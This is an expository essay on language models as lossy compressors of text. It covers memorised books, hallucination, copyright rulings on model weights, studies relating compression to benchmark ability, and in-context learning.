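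As developers train on more text, the weights have less capacity for each byte of it. Under the 3.6-bit estimate, Llama 2 70B has one bit of capacity for every 40 bytes of training text. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, has one bit for about every 2,000 bytes, or one yes-or-no answer per page. The weights can therefore store almost nothing specific to an average web page.

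### Books that survived almost whole

These results describe typical passages, but some texts differ greatly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing it exactly.

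Even a passage that just meets the one-in-a-thousand threshold has a code length of only 10 bits, whereas 50 tokens of ordinary text would take about 108 bits at the rate used above. The difference must come from the weights. Some passages far exceeded the threshold. For example, a Llama 1 model with 30 billion weights had a 35 per cent chance of reproducing one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* word for word.

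Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. The team recovered a near-perfect copy of the entire Harry Potter book from it. In June 2025 the journalist Timothy B. Lee reported results from the first version of the study under a much stricter standard, which counted a passage as memorised only if the model had at least a one-in-two chance of reproducing it. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the Harry Potter book but only 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. The older Llama 1 65B had memorised 4.4 per cent of the Harry Potter book.

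Commercial chatbots hold books too. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested four models widely used in 2025 in *Extracting books from production language models*. They recovered up to 95.8 per cent of a book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3. GPT-4.1 produced about 4 per cent and then refused to continue. A low figure for a commercial product is hard to interpret because a refusal hides what the weights contain.

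Morris and colleagues warn that a model's output does not always prove memorisation, since people can prompt a model to produce almost any string. This is a concern for a short phrase, but hardly for a whole novel. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the Harry Potter book from only its first few words, so the rest had to come from the weights.

### Why repeated passages survive and rare ones do not

*The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters. At 0.54 bits per byte, it would take up 18 kilobytes, less than a millionth of the estimated capacity of a 70-billion-weight model. Such a model has room for any particular book but not for all books.

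Repetition strongly influences which passages a model keeps. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so a passage counts once for each time it appears. Suppose that storing a passage uses 100 bits of capacity and saves 100 bits each time the passage appears. If it appears a thousand times, the same storage saves 100,000 bits. General patterns save even more. A grammatical pattern that saves a hundredth of a bit on each of a billion sentences saves 10 million bits.

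Training also makes the weights retain repeated passages better than rare ones. Each time a passage appears, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make that passage more likely. If the passage never returns, later updates largely erase the change. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once.

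Developers delete duplicate pages before training, but a famous paragraph still recurs in reviews, study guides and fan sites, on pages that otherwise have little in common. This repetition is probably a large part of why Llama 3.1 70B held so much more of *Harry Potter* than of *Sandman Slim*. There may be other reasons, and Cooper and colleagues write that the causes of memorisation are "not fully understood".

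### The blurry JPEG

Chiang, a science fiction writer, made his comparison in "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", a *New Yorker* essay of February 2023. It opens with a photocopier at a German construction company. A floor plan labelled three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. To save memory, the machine had stored one image for several patches that looked alike. The copied numbers were sharp, so the error was easy to miss.

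Chiang thought that ChatGPT did something similar with the web, keeping an approximation and filling the gaps with plausible text. He also argued that this loss made it look cleverer. ChatGPT could rarely quote exactly, so it rephrased, and a student who rephrases a textbook seems to understand it better than one who recites it.

The usual reply is that a model, unlike a JPEG of a photograph, also stores rules it can reuse. Chiang partly anticipated this. He pointed out that the best way to compress a huge file of worked sums is to discover the rules of arithmetic, and he took GPT-3's mistakes with large numbers as a sign that it had not done so. Learning the rules would save a model a lot of space. There are 8.1 billion ways to add two five-digit numbers. A table of all the answers would take about 17 gigabytes, more than half the estimated capacity of a 70-billion-weight model, while the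 procedure for carrying digits fits in a few lines. A model that reliably gets such sums right has almost certainly learned some procedure. The experiments by Morris and colleagues also support the reply, because their networks began learning general patterns once they ran out of room for individual passages.

Llama 3.1 70B kept one novel almost word for word and almost nothing of another. This makes the comparison to an evenly blurred image misleading too, since a JPEG normally loses fine detail across the whole image.

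Chiang wrote that if a model's output became good enough to train new models on, that should give people confidence in its quality, though he suspected that this would take a major breakthrough. Developers such as the K2 Team now routinely train models on such output. By Chiang's test, the comparison is weaker than it was in 2023. It still works well for obscure facts, which follow no rule that a model could learn, so the detail is either in the weights or lost.

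### Invented facts

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state false things fluently and in convincing detail. Chiang described these errors as compression artefacts, like the wrong room sizes on the photocopy.

A little-known chemist's birth year might appear only once in the training text. The network may have learned that such biographies give a year, and that this one probably falls in a certain 50-year range. If the weights no longer hold the year itself, the network keeps its loss low by spreading the probability evenly over all 50 years. The sampling routine then picks one, which will be wrong 98 per cent of the time, though the sentence will read just as smoothly as a correct one. OpenAI researchers led by Adam Kalai formalised a related argument in 2025. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least a fifth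 of birthdays wrong.

Lossy storage explains why the model lacks the fact, but not why it answers anyway. In the example, no single year stands out in the network's probabilities, which is a clear sign that it lacks the fact, and a model could learn to answer "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues blame much of the problem on tests that give no credit for that answer, so a model scores better by guessing.

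Some errors also concern facts that the weights do hold. Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time. The connection was often in the weights, but the model could use it in only one direction. Models also make mistakes about documents in the prompt, which they don't need to have stored in the weights.

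### Do the weights contain a copy in law?

Courts have had to decide whether weights can count as a copy of a protected work. This matters because US courts can order infringing copies destroyed, and Cooper and colleagues note that this could include a model. Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argues that a model has memorised a text if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. On this view, such a model is a copy as soon as training ends, even if no user ever asks for the text.

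The Munich Regional Court reached a similar conclusion on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which represents German composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine well-known writers. OpenAI argued that its models learn general patterns and do not store particular pieces of training data, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. The court found that two versions of ChatGPT's model, 4 and 4o, contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that it did not matter that the weights held them as probabilities. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes the observation that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%".

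European law allows some copying for text and data mining. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court accepted this exception for assembling the training data but not for training the model itself. The ruling is not final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

In the same month, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. In a passage quoted by IRIS Merlin, a European legal database, Mrs Justice Smith held that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns and features. The two cases concerned different kinds of model and different evidence, so both courts could be right about their own facts. But the London reasoning is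 hard to apply to a model that can recite a novel, because its weights also hold the novel as learned patterns. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* quotes her view that the point of law is "both novel and important". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) announced the hearing at the Court of Appeal.

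The Munich court went further in a second GEMA case, against the music generator Suno, which Rath reported on 31 July in *Klage der Gema* (2026). According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), this time the court itself compared the model's storage to JPEG and MP3 files. It treated memorised songs like a JPEG of a protected photograph, which is a copy even though some detail is missing.

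The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, began with a Hungarian publisher's complaint about the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the court. Two more generative AI cases are pending before the court, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

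In the United States, the 2025 ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta* did not analyse whether weights are copies, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) points out. An expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. This is consistent with the recovery of *Harry Potter*, because memorisation varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey.

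Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, think that under current law US courts will most likely decide work by work whether a model contains a copy, and will find one only where the text is easy to extract. They consider this outcome unsatisfying. Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*, even if Meta had trained it on both.

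## Does better compression bring more ability, or understanding?

Pre-training makes a network better at compressing text, but that alone doesn't explain why a good compressor of text should also answer questions and write programs. The usual explanation is older than today's language models. In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter founded the Hutter Prize, which rewards people for compressing a file of Wikipedia text as far as they can. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, explain that the prize rests on the idea that compressing information is equivalent to intelligence. Hutter meant intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments.

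### From Hutter to Sutskever

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, applied this idea to language models. In a public conversation in March 2023, which Miessler (2026) quotes in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, he called text "a projection of the world". To compress text really well, he said, a network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text", including people's hopes and motives. His argument can be set out in four steps:

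1. People write about the world, so regularities in the world leave regularities in text.
2. Grammar and word frequencies account for only some of these regularities. To predict text well enough, a network must also capture facts about the things the text describes.
3. Better prediction means better compression.
4. A network that compresses text well enough therefore contains a model of the world, which it can use for other tasks.

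In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) retell Sutskever's example of a detective story. Near the end, the detective is about to name the murderer, and the network has to predict the name. To give the right name a high probability, the network must have kept track of the facts, the lies and the motives, because always guessing a stock culprit such as the butler will not work.

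The example also shows how little of the code length may depend on understanding. If there are ten suspects, a network that gives each the same probability needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to encode the murderer's name. A network that identifies the murderer with near certainty needs almost none. At 0.54 bits per byte, a novel as long as *The Great Gatsby* takes about 146,000 bits, so identifying the murderer shortens the code by about one part in 44,000. A network that can follow the plot will save bits in other places too, but most of the code length is spent on wording that has little to do with the crime. A network can therefore reach a fairly low loss without being able to identify the murderer, but once it has learned the easy patterns, it can only reduce the loss further by learning the hard ones.

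The weak point of the argument is the phrase "well enough". The argument is most convincing for a nearly perfect predictor, and it does not establish what loss would be sufficient or whether training will reach it. The last step is also uncertain, because a network may hold information that it can use in some ways but not others. For example, GPT-4 could often name a celebrity's parent, but could much less often name the celebrity when given the parent.

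### A test with 31 models

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of whether better compressors are more capable. Earlier studies had mostly compared versions of the same model. Huang and colleagues compared 31 public base models from developers who used different training data, vocabularies and designs. They measured each model's code length in bits per character, so that models with different vocabularies could be compared. They also gave every model the same context length, 1,900 tokens, because a model predicts better when it can see more of the preceding text.

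The team used the newest text available at the time to avoid testing models on their own training data. It collected 131 million characters of web pages, 98 million of computer code and 101 million of mathematics papers, all from June to October 2023. It then compared how well models compressed the web pages with their scores on five benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, how well they compressed the code with their scores on three programming benchmarks, and how well they compressed the papers with their scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

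The models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was close to a straight line. The correlation was about −0.95 in each of the three areas and −0.93 for the overall averages, where −1 would be a perfect line. The line typically missed a model's average score by about 3 percentage points, and rewording the prompts can easily shift a score by that much. Two models with unusual designs, Mixtral and Jamba, also fitted the line.

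The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the task. Compression of web pages was a poor predictor of mathematics scores, as was compression of code for general knowledge. For MMLU, a benchmark based largely on exams and textbooks, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. This fits Sutskever's argument, since a model that predicts mathematics papers well should know some mathematics. But it also means no single compression figure measures a model's general ability.

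The team left three of Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because the models' pre-training data probably included benchmark questions. Excluding them was sensible, but it also strengthened the correlation, because they had scored above the fitted line.

Huang and colleagues call the relation a "universal principle", which goes further than their evidence. A larger network trained on more text will usually both compress better and score higher, so the correlation can't show that one causes the other. The average of a dozen benchmarks is a narrow measure of intelligence, and all the questions fitted into 2,048 tokens. They also studied only well-trained models and warned that the relation may not hold for weaker ones.

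The team excluded fine-tuned models because these have learned to predict answers to requests rather than arbitrary text, so their bits per character on a web page are a poor measure of how useful they are. The team also cited a common belief that intelligence comes from pre-training and changes little afterwards, but their results cannot support it because they did not test any fine-tuned models. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) makes a similar point about run-time software, which these studies leave out even though it can greatly increase what a model achieves.

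### Where the relation holds and where it fails

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed one feature of training at a time to find out what produces the relation. For each of more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training), they compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

Two networks trained on the same data that had the same loss on general text also had nearly the same loss on the answers, even when one was a Transformer and the other a Mamba network, which has a very different design. Changing the training data shifted the relation between the two losses. Two networks can therefore compress a text equally well and still differ in ability because they learned from different data. Huang and colleagues found that models from many developers fell on one line, perhaps because those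 developers used broadly similar text.

However, a lower loss on correct answers does not always mean more correct answers. On one set of science questions, the Mamba network's loss fell as expected, but its accuracy never rose above chance. It assigned higher probability to the correct answers, but the increase was too small to make it choose them more often than guessing would.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the link between loss and ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence". Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token. They rely on this correspondence in their own work, provided the training data stays the same, but they also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve predictably as training is scaled up. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that, for models with 153 million to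 1.5 billion weights, benchmark results mostly agreed with the loss but varied much more between checkpoints. Loss is therefore a better guide to average performance than to performance on any particular task.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found that a straight line no longer described the relation between compression and programming ability. On the earlier Python benchmarks, they saw no clear relation between compression and scores for several newer code models. Formatting was part of the problem, because a base model may write its answer in a form that the scoring program cannot read. On one benchmark, 136 answers from a small model, StarCoder2-3B, came out empty.

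The team therefore gave each model a short course of extra training on 4,995 examples, meant to teach the format without adding new knowledge. StarCoder2-3B then produced only one empty answer. The team also widened the tests to include repairing and explaining code in several languages, and measured compression on code from projects created between May and November 2024. The relation reappeared, but as a curve:

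log(score) ≈ a − b × (bits per character)

The correlation with the logarithm of the score was −0.956. On this curve, equal savings in bits multiply the score by the same factor. If one saving raises a score from 20 to 30, the next saving of the same size raises it to 45, whereas a straight line would give 40. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier line was a short stretch of this curve. The curve cannot continue indefinitely either, since scores stop at 100 per cent.

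The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025). The team made 50 variants of a model with one billion weights and trained each on another 100 billion tokens. The variants differed in their mix of text, how the team filtered it, and the training objective. Some learned to fill gaps in a passage, either in addition to predicting the next token or instead of it.

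The team then fine-tuned all 50 variants and compared them in 1,225 pairs, checking whether the variant with the lower perplexity before fine-tuning, and so the better compression, did better afterwards. It did in only 33 per cent of pairs for common-sense reasoning, 38 per cent for questions with retrieved documents and 35 per cent for questions without them. Guessing would be right half the time.

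The change of objective is probably a large part of the reason. A network trained to fill gaps may be worse at predicting the next token but still learn things that help after fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues measured how well the variants filled gaps, and this measure predicted the better model in 61 to 70 per cent of pairs. The variants were also all the same size, so the experiment lacked the large differences in scale that help produce a neat line in other studies.

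These results are compatible. Compression is a good guide to ability when developers train the same kind of network for longer or make it larger, but a much worse one when they change what the network learns from or how it learns. The choice of measure matters too. *Compression Hacking* (2025) tested a measure based on a model's internal representations instead of its code length. That measure's correlation with ability was at least 0.83 within each family of models but only 0.445 across families.

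### Solving puzzles without any training text

All of these models had already trained on large collections of text, but Liao and Gu tried to get ability from compression without pre-training. They used ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test how quickly a system can learn something new. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

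Liao and Gu's system, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights, about a millionth as many as Llama 2 70B. It starts afresh on every puzzle and learns only from that puzzle. It tries to find the shortest program that prints the complete puzzle, with any answer allowed in the missing grid. A program that contains the puzzle's rule can be much shorter than one that lists every square separately, and it will probably use the same rule to fill in the missing grid.

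Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Liao and Gu fixed the general form of the program in advance. It draws random numbers z and feeds them to the network, which gives a probability for each colour in each square. Training then minimises

loss = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) − log p(known grids)

The first term of the loss is the amount of information needed to specify useful numbers z instead of ordinary random noise. The second is the code length of the grids that the puzzle provides. The missing grid adds nothing to the loss, so the network can fill it in freely. The system outputs its answer after 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes.

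In one puzzle, light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each box depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 steps the network had learned to copy the lines. By step 200 it was filling the spaces between them with blobs of colour, and by step 350 it had matched each direction with its colour. When training ended, only four of the 18 parts of z still held any information. They contained the positions of the lines and the colour for each direction, which is most of what someone would need to describe the solution.

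CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles, with two guesses at each. Liao and Gu compare this with several other methods:

| Method | Data it learned from | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, a standard image network | The puzzle itself | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% |
| Brute-force search for rules | None | 40% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | ARC-AGI puzzles | 40.3% |
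| OpenAI's o3 | Internet-scale data | 87.5% |

The methods were not all tested on the same puzzles, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, 20 per cent is remarkable for a network trained on only one puzzle. It shows that a system can solve some unfamiliar problems without training on any web text.

Human knowledge entered the system through the network's design. Liao and Gu made the network work the same way when a puzzle is rotated, flipped or recoloured, and they built in operations such as shifting a pattern by one square. They used the ARC-AGI training puzzles to help choose this design. The U-Net had the same data and solved almost nothing, so the result depends heavily on the network's design and the compression objective.

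The system is not a strict compressor either. A complete program would have to include the 76,000 weights, which the loss does not count. At two bytes each, they would take up 152 kilobytes, far more than the puzzle itself. CompressARC shows that looking for a short description can lead to the right rule, even if the complete description is not short.

Its ability is also narrow. It solves only grid puzzles, and it can continue a pattern for a short distance but not a long one. Liao and Gu wanted to challenge the assumption that intelligence must come from massive pre-training. They have a good counterexample for one kind of reasoning, but they have not shown how to get broad competence without broad data.

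### Kepler and the stenographer

A system may solve problems without understanding them, at least in the ordinary sense. Some theorists think compression also settles whether a system understands. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression". Queloz and Beckmann, who work in philosophy and AI, disagree and use the history of astronomy to explain why.

In the sixteenth century, Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets with great precision. Johannes Kepler later reduced two decades of these records to three laws of planetary motion. Queloz and Beckmann ask us to imagine a stenographer who copies Brahe's records in shorthand. Both Kepler and the stenographer make the records shorter, but only Kepler helps us understand the planets. His laws describe regularities in how planets move, so we can use them to predict where Venus will be next month. We cannot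 predict any planet's position from the shorthand, because it relies on regularities in how Brahe wrote.

A defender of Chaitin's view can reasonably reply that shorthand is worse compression. Each new observation takes the stenographer about as much space as the last, while Kepler needs only his laws, a few numbers for each orbit and some small corrections. In a two-part code, which counts the length of the model as well as the data, Kepler's total falls further below the stenographer's as observations accumulate. Isaac Newton does better still, because his laws also cover moons, comets and tides. On this view, understanding is compression over a wide range of data, so the stenographer has only a little understanding.

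Queloz and Beckmann agree that deeper understanding allows more compression over more kinds of data, and that even a zip program finds real patterns in a file. But they distinguish understanding from the compression it produces, which they call its "representational shadow". In their account, understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts are connected. This model makes events easier to predict, and therefore quicker to describe.

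The disagreement affects how we should read a compression score. Systems can shorten the same data by using very different patterns, and the size of the file does not show which ones a system used. Chaitin's view might be enough if we could measure compression over every kind of data, but we only have limited samples. A language model's score in bits per character combines savings from spelling, grammar, stock phrases and facts about the world. To learn which of these a model has captured, we have to test it in other ways, for example with new cases or questions about what would happen if something were different.

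Queloz and Beckmann also explain why human understanding often takes the form of short laws. People have limited memories and need to demonstrate and teach what they know, so they favour a simple model even when a complicated one predicts slightly better. A network trained only to predict is under much less pressure to be simple, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which gives accurate predictions but is too complicated to explain. By this account, a network's lack of neat principles would not prove that it understands nothing.

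### Networks that predict orbits

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment much like the Kepler example. They trained a Transformer to predict the positions of planets, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, but the forces it predicted implied a law of gravity that made no sense. The network could predict orbits without having learned Newton's explanation for them.

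Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The network started training with no information that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001. Even after 20 billion tokens, it had learned only a rough map of space. Without accurate distances, it could not work out a force that depends on distance.

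Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training positions to help it handle its own small errors. With a long context, the network learned to fit an ellipse through the earlier positions and continue the curve, much as Kepler did. When they limited the context to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of forces, as in Newton's account. The network's understanding of planets therefore depended on how its designers had set it up.

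These experiments count against the strong form of Sutskever's argument, which holds that good prediction must reveal the process behind the data. But planetary orbits are a narrow subject. Kepler's ellipses already predict them very well, so learning the law of gravity too would improve a network's predictions only slightly. Web text also covers tides, comets and cannonballs, and one law that explains them all would save more bits. Training on web text is therefore more likely to lead a model to learn deeper regularities, although we cannot determine from the orbit experiments whether it does.

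### How people and models group concepts

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of compression, the grouping of things into categories. People group thousands of species under the word "bird", for example, which saves effort but loses detail. Shani and colleagues compared human categories with those implied by more than 40 language models. The human data came from psychology experiments of the 1970s and covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and fruit.

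A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The researchers sorted the embeddings into groups using a standard method called k-means. These groups agreed fairly well with the human categories, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Model size had little effect on the score. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

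The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's embeddings reflected this, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between closeness and human typicality judgements was below 0.2.

The team then gave each set of groups a score:

score = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from the centre of the group)

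I(X; C) is how much we learn about which item X is from knowing its group C. It is small when the items fall into a few large groups. The second term is small when the items in each group have similar embeddings, and β sets that term's weight. A low score therefore means compact, tidy groups. The models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards statistical efficiency, while people keep untidier concepts that help them reason flexibly.

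The difference in typicality is the more convincing result. The comparison of scores favours the models, because k-means chooses groups to make the second term small, and people do not form categories for that purpose. The experiment also examined embeddings rather than asking the models which birds were more typical. A model might answer that question correctly even if the distances between its embeddings do not match human judgements.

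Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between the compactness of a model's concepts and its MMLU score. This does not contradict Huang and colleagues, who measured a different quantity, the number of bits a model needs to encode new text. Models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher on MMLU, with a correlation of −0.89.

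## Why can a text predictor do tasks it was never trained for?

Base models that predict text better also tend to score higher on tests of arithmetic, translation and programming, although pre-training does not target these tasks specifically. The usual explanation is that the training text contains calculations, translations and programs, so a network that learns to predict it gets practice at these tasks. It is less clear how far the ability extends to tasks that the text does not contain.

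### Tasks hidden in web pages

Before 2019, developers usually trained a separate system for each language task on thousands of labelled examples. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 as a possible way around this work. A system for a single task estimates p(output | input). A general system also has to take account of which task it is doing:

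p(output | input, task)

People can describe a task in words, so one piece of text can contain the description, the input and the output. For example, it might contain "Translate to French", then an English sentence, then its French translation. A language model estimates how likely the last part is, given the rest. If it predicted every token as well as possible, it would also predict the answers as well as possible. Radford and colleagues expected that a real network could get close enough to this ideal to perform such tasks, but they called this a "speculation".

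"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" describes a test of whether a text predictor could learn tasks from examples in ordinary text. The researchers trained networks of up to 1.5 billion weights, the largest called GPT-2, on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. Some pages happen to demonstrate translation, as when a writer quotes a French saying and adds the English in brackets. Others contain "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) followed by a summary, so the researchers could get GPT-2 to summarise an article by putting "TL;DR:" at the end.

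On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, while people score about 89. Radford and colleagues report that GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using any of the 127,000 training examples. It often took shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage. GPT-2 also translated French into English, though badly. It is surprising that it could translate at all, because the team had tried to remove pages in other languages from its training text, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes.

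Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, gives several short examples of tasks hidden in text prediction in *Six intuitions about large language models*. One is the sentence "The word for 'pretty' in Spanish is", which continues with "bonita". Suppose a network has learned only that a Spanish word comes next and considers 10,000 words equally likely. It needs 13.3 bits to encode "bonita". If it has also learned that the word should be an adjective, it might have 1,000 candidates and need 10 bits. A network that can translate might have only four candidates, including "linda" and "guapa", and need 2 bits. Training rewards each reduction in bits, so it rewards learning to translate.

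Another example begins "First grade arithmetic exam: 3 + 8 + 4 =". A network that assigns equal probability to every whole number from 1 to 20 needs 4.3 bits to encode "15", while one that can add needs almost none. A sum this short probably appears on the web, so a network could also memorize the answer, but it could not memorize every long sum.

A third example, "I was laughing the entire time, the movie was", requires an inference. "Good" and "bad" are both common after "the movie was", and a network that gives them equal odds has a loss of 1 bit. It avoids most of that loss if it has learned that people who laugh at a film usually enjoy it. But if an earlier sentence describes the film as a solemn tragedy, the laughter suggests that it was bad. To predict the word well in both cases, the network has to combine the laughter with the kind of film.

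Many next words do not test any recognisable skill. Wei shows a sentence about the Transformer that continues with "relies", and he labels this prediction "impossible task?", because many other verbs would have fitted. He describes the total loss as a weighted sum over an enormous number of small tasks:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

The parts of L need not fall together. A network may master grammar early and still be improving at arithmetic much later. Wei uses this to explain "emergent" abilities, which are absent in small models and present in large ones, even though the total loss falls smoothly. Some of the sudden jumps come from the scoring, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. When only complete answers count, steady progress on individual digits looks like a sudden jump. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get a five-digit answer right only about 3 per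 cent of the time, while one that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time will get the answer right about 59 per cent of the time.

### Learning from the prompt

OpenAI's GPT-3, published in 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. When its developers put a few solved examples in the prompt before a new case, the model did much better on many tasks, although its weights stayed the same. This is called in-context learning. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 got 34 per cent of sums right without examples and about 80 per cent with them. The developers searched the training data for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17 of them. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation rather than recalling answers.

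Researchers disagree about what the examples do. According to one account, the network learned the tasks in pre-training, and the examples only show which one the user wants. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues put this in terms of probability in 2021:

p(answer | prompt) = Σₖ p(answer | task k, prompt) · p(task k | prompt)

Each example in the prompt makes some tasks more likely and others less likely. After "sea → mer, dog → chien", the task is almost certainly English-to-French translation, so the model should follow "cat" with "chat".

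An experiment that Wei describes supports this account. The examples in GPT-3's prompt had randomly chosen labels, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative", but the model's accuracy barely fell. It apparently learned the format and the possible answers from the examples, and relied on pre-training for the rest.

A harsher test reversed all the labels in the prompt. Small models still called good reviews positive, but the largest models, including Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights, tended to follow the reversed labels. They must have learned the reversed connection from the prompt, since it contradicted what they had learned in pre-training.

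The design of the Transformer helps to explain how a network with fixed weights can do this. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook entry *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), points out that its central operation, called attention, is a form of kernel smoothing, a statistical method from 1964. Given known pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input x₀, the method predicts an average of the known outputs:

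ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x₀) / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x₀)

K measures how similar two inputs are, so examples more similar to the new input count for more. Suppose a prompt contains two positive reviews, each counted as +1, and one negative review, counted as −1. If their similarities to a new review are 6, 3 and 1, the prediction is (6 + 3 − 1)/10 = 0.8, or clearly positive. Reversing the labels changes the prediction to −0.8, even though the formula stays the same.

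A real network stacks many layers of attention with other calculations between them, so this is only a sketch. Knowing the operation also does not explain why it works so well at this scale. Shalizi notes that researchers worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything comparable to today's language models.

In-context learning can arise without web text. In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch on lists of numbers, each generated by a different random linear function. The networks could then work out a new function from examples in the prompt about as accurately as the standard statistical method. In-context learning seems to depend on training data in which earlier items help to predict later ones, as they do in glossaries, tables and lists of exercises on the web.

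### FLAN and the limits of prediction alone

GPT-3 was often much weaker without examples in the prompt. In 2021 a Google team led by Wei showed that a short period of instruction tuning could reduce this weakness. They started with a pre-trained LaMDA network with 137 billion weights and called the tuned version FLAN. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and sorted them into 12 kinds of task. To test one kind, they tuned the network only on the others. For example, the version they tested on deciding whether one sentence follows from another was tuned without any such exercises.

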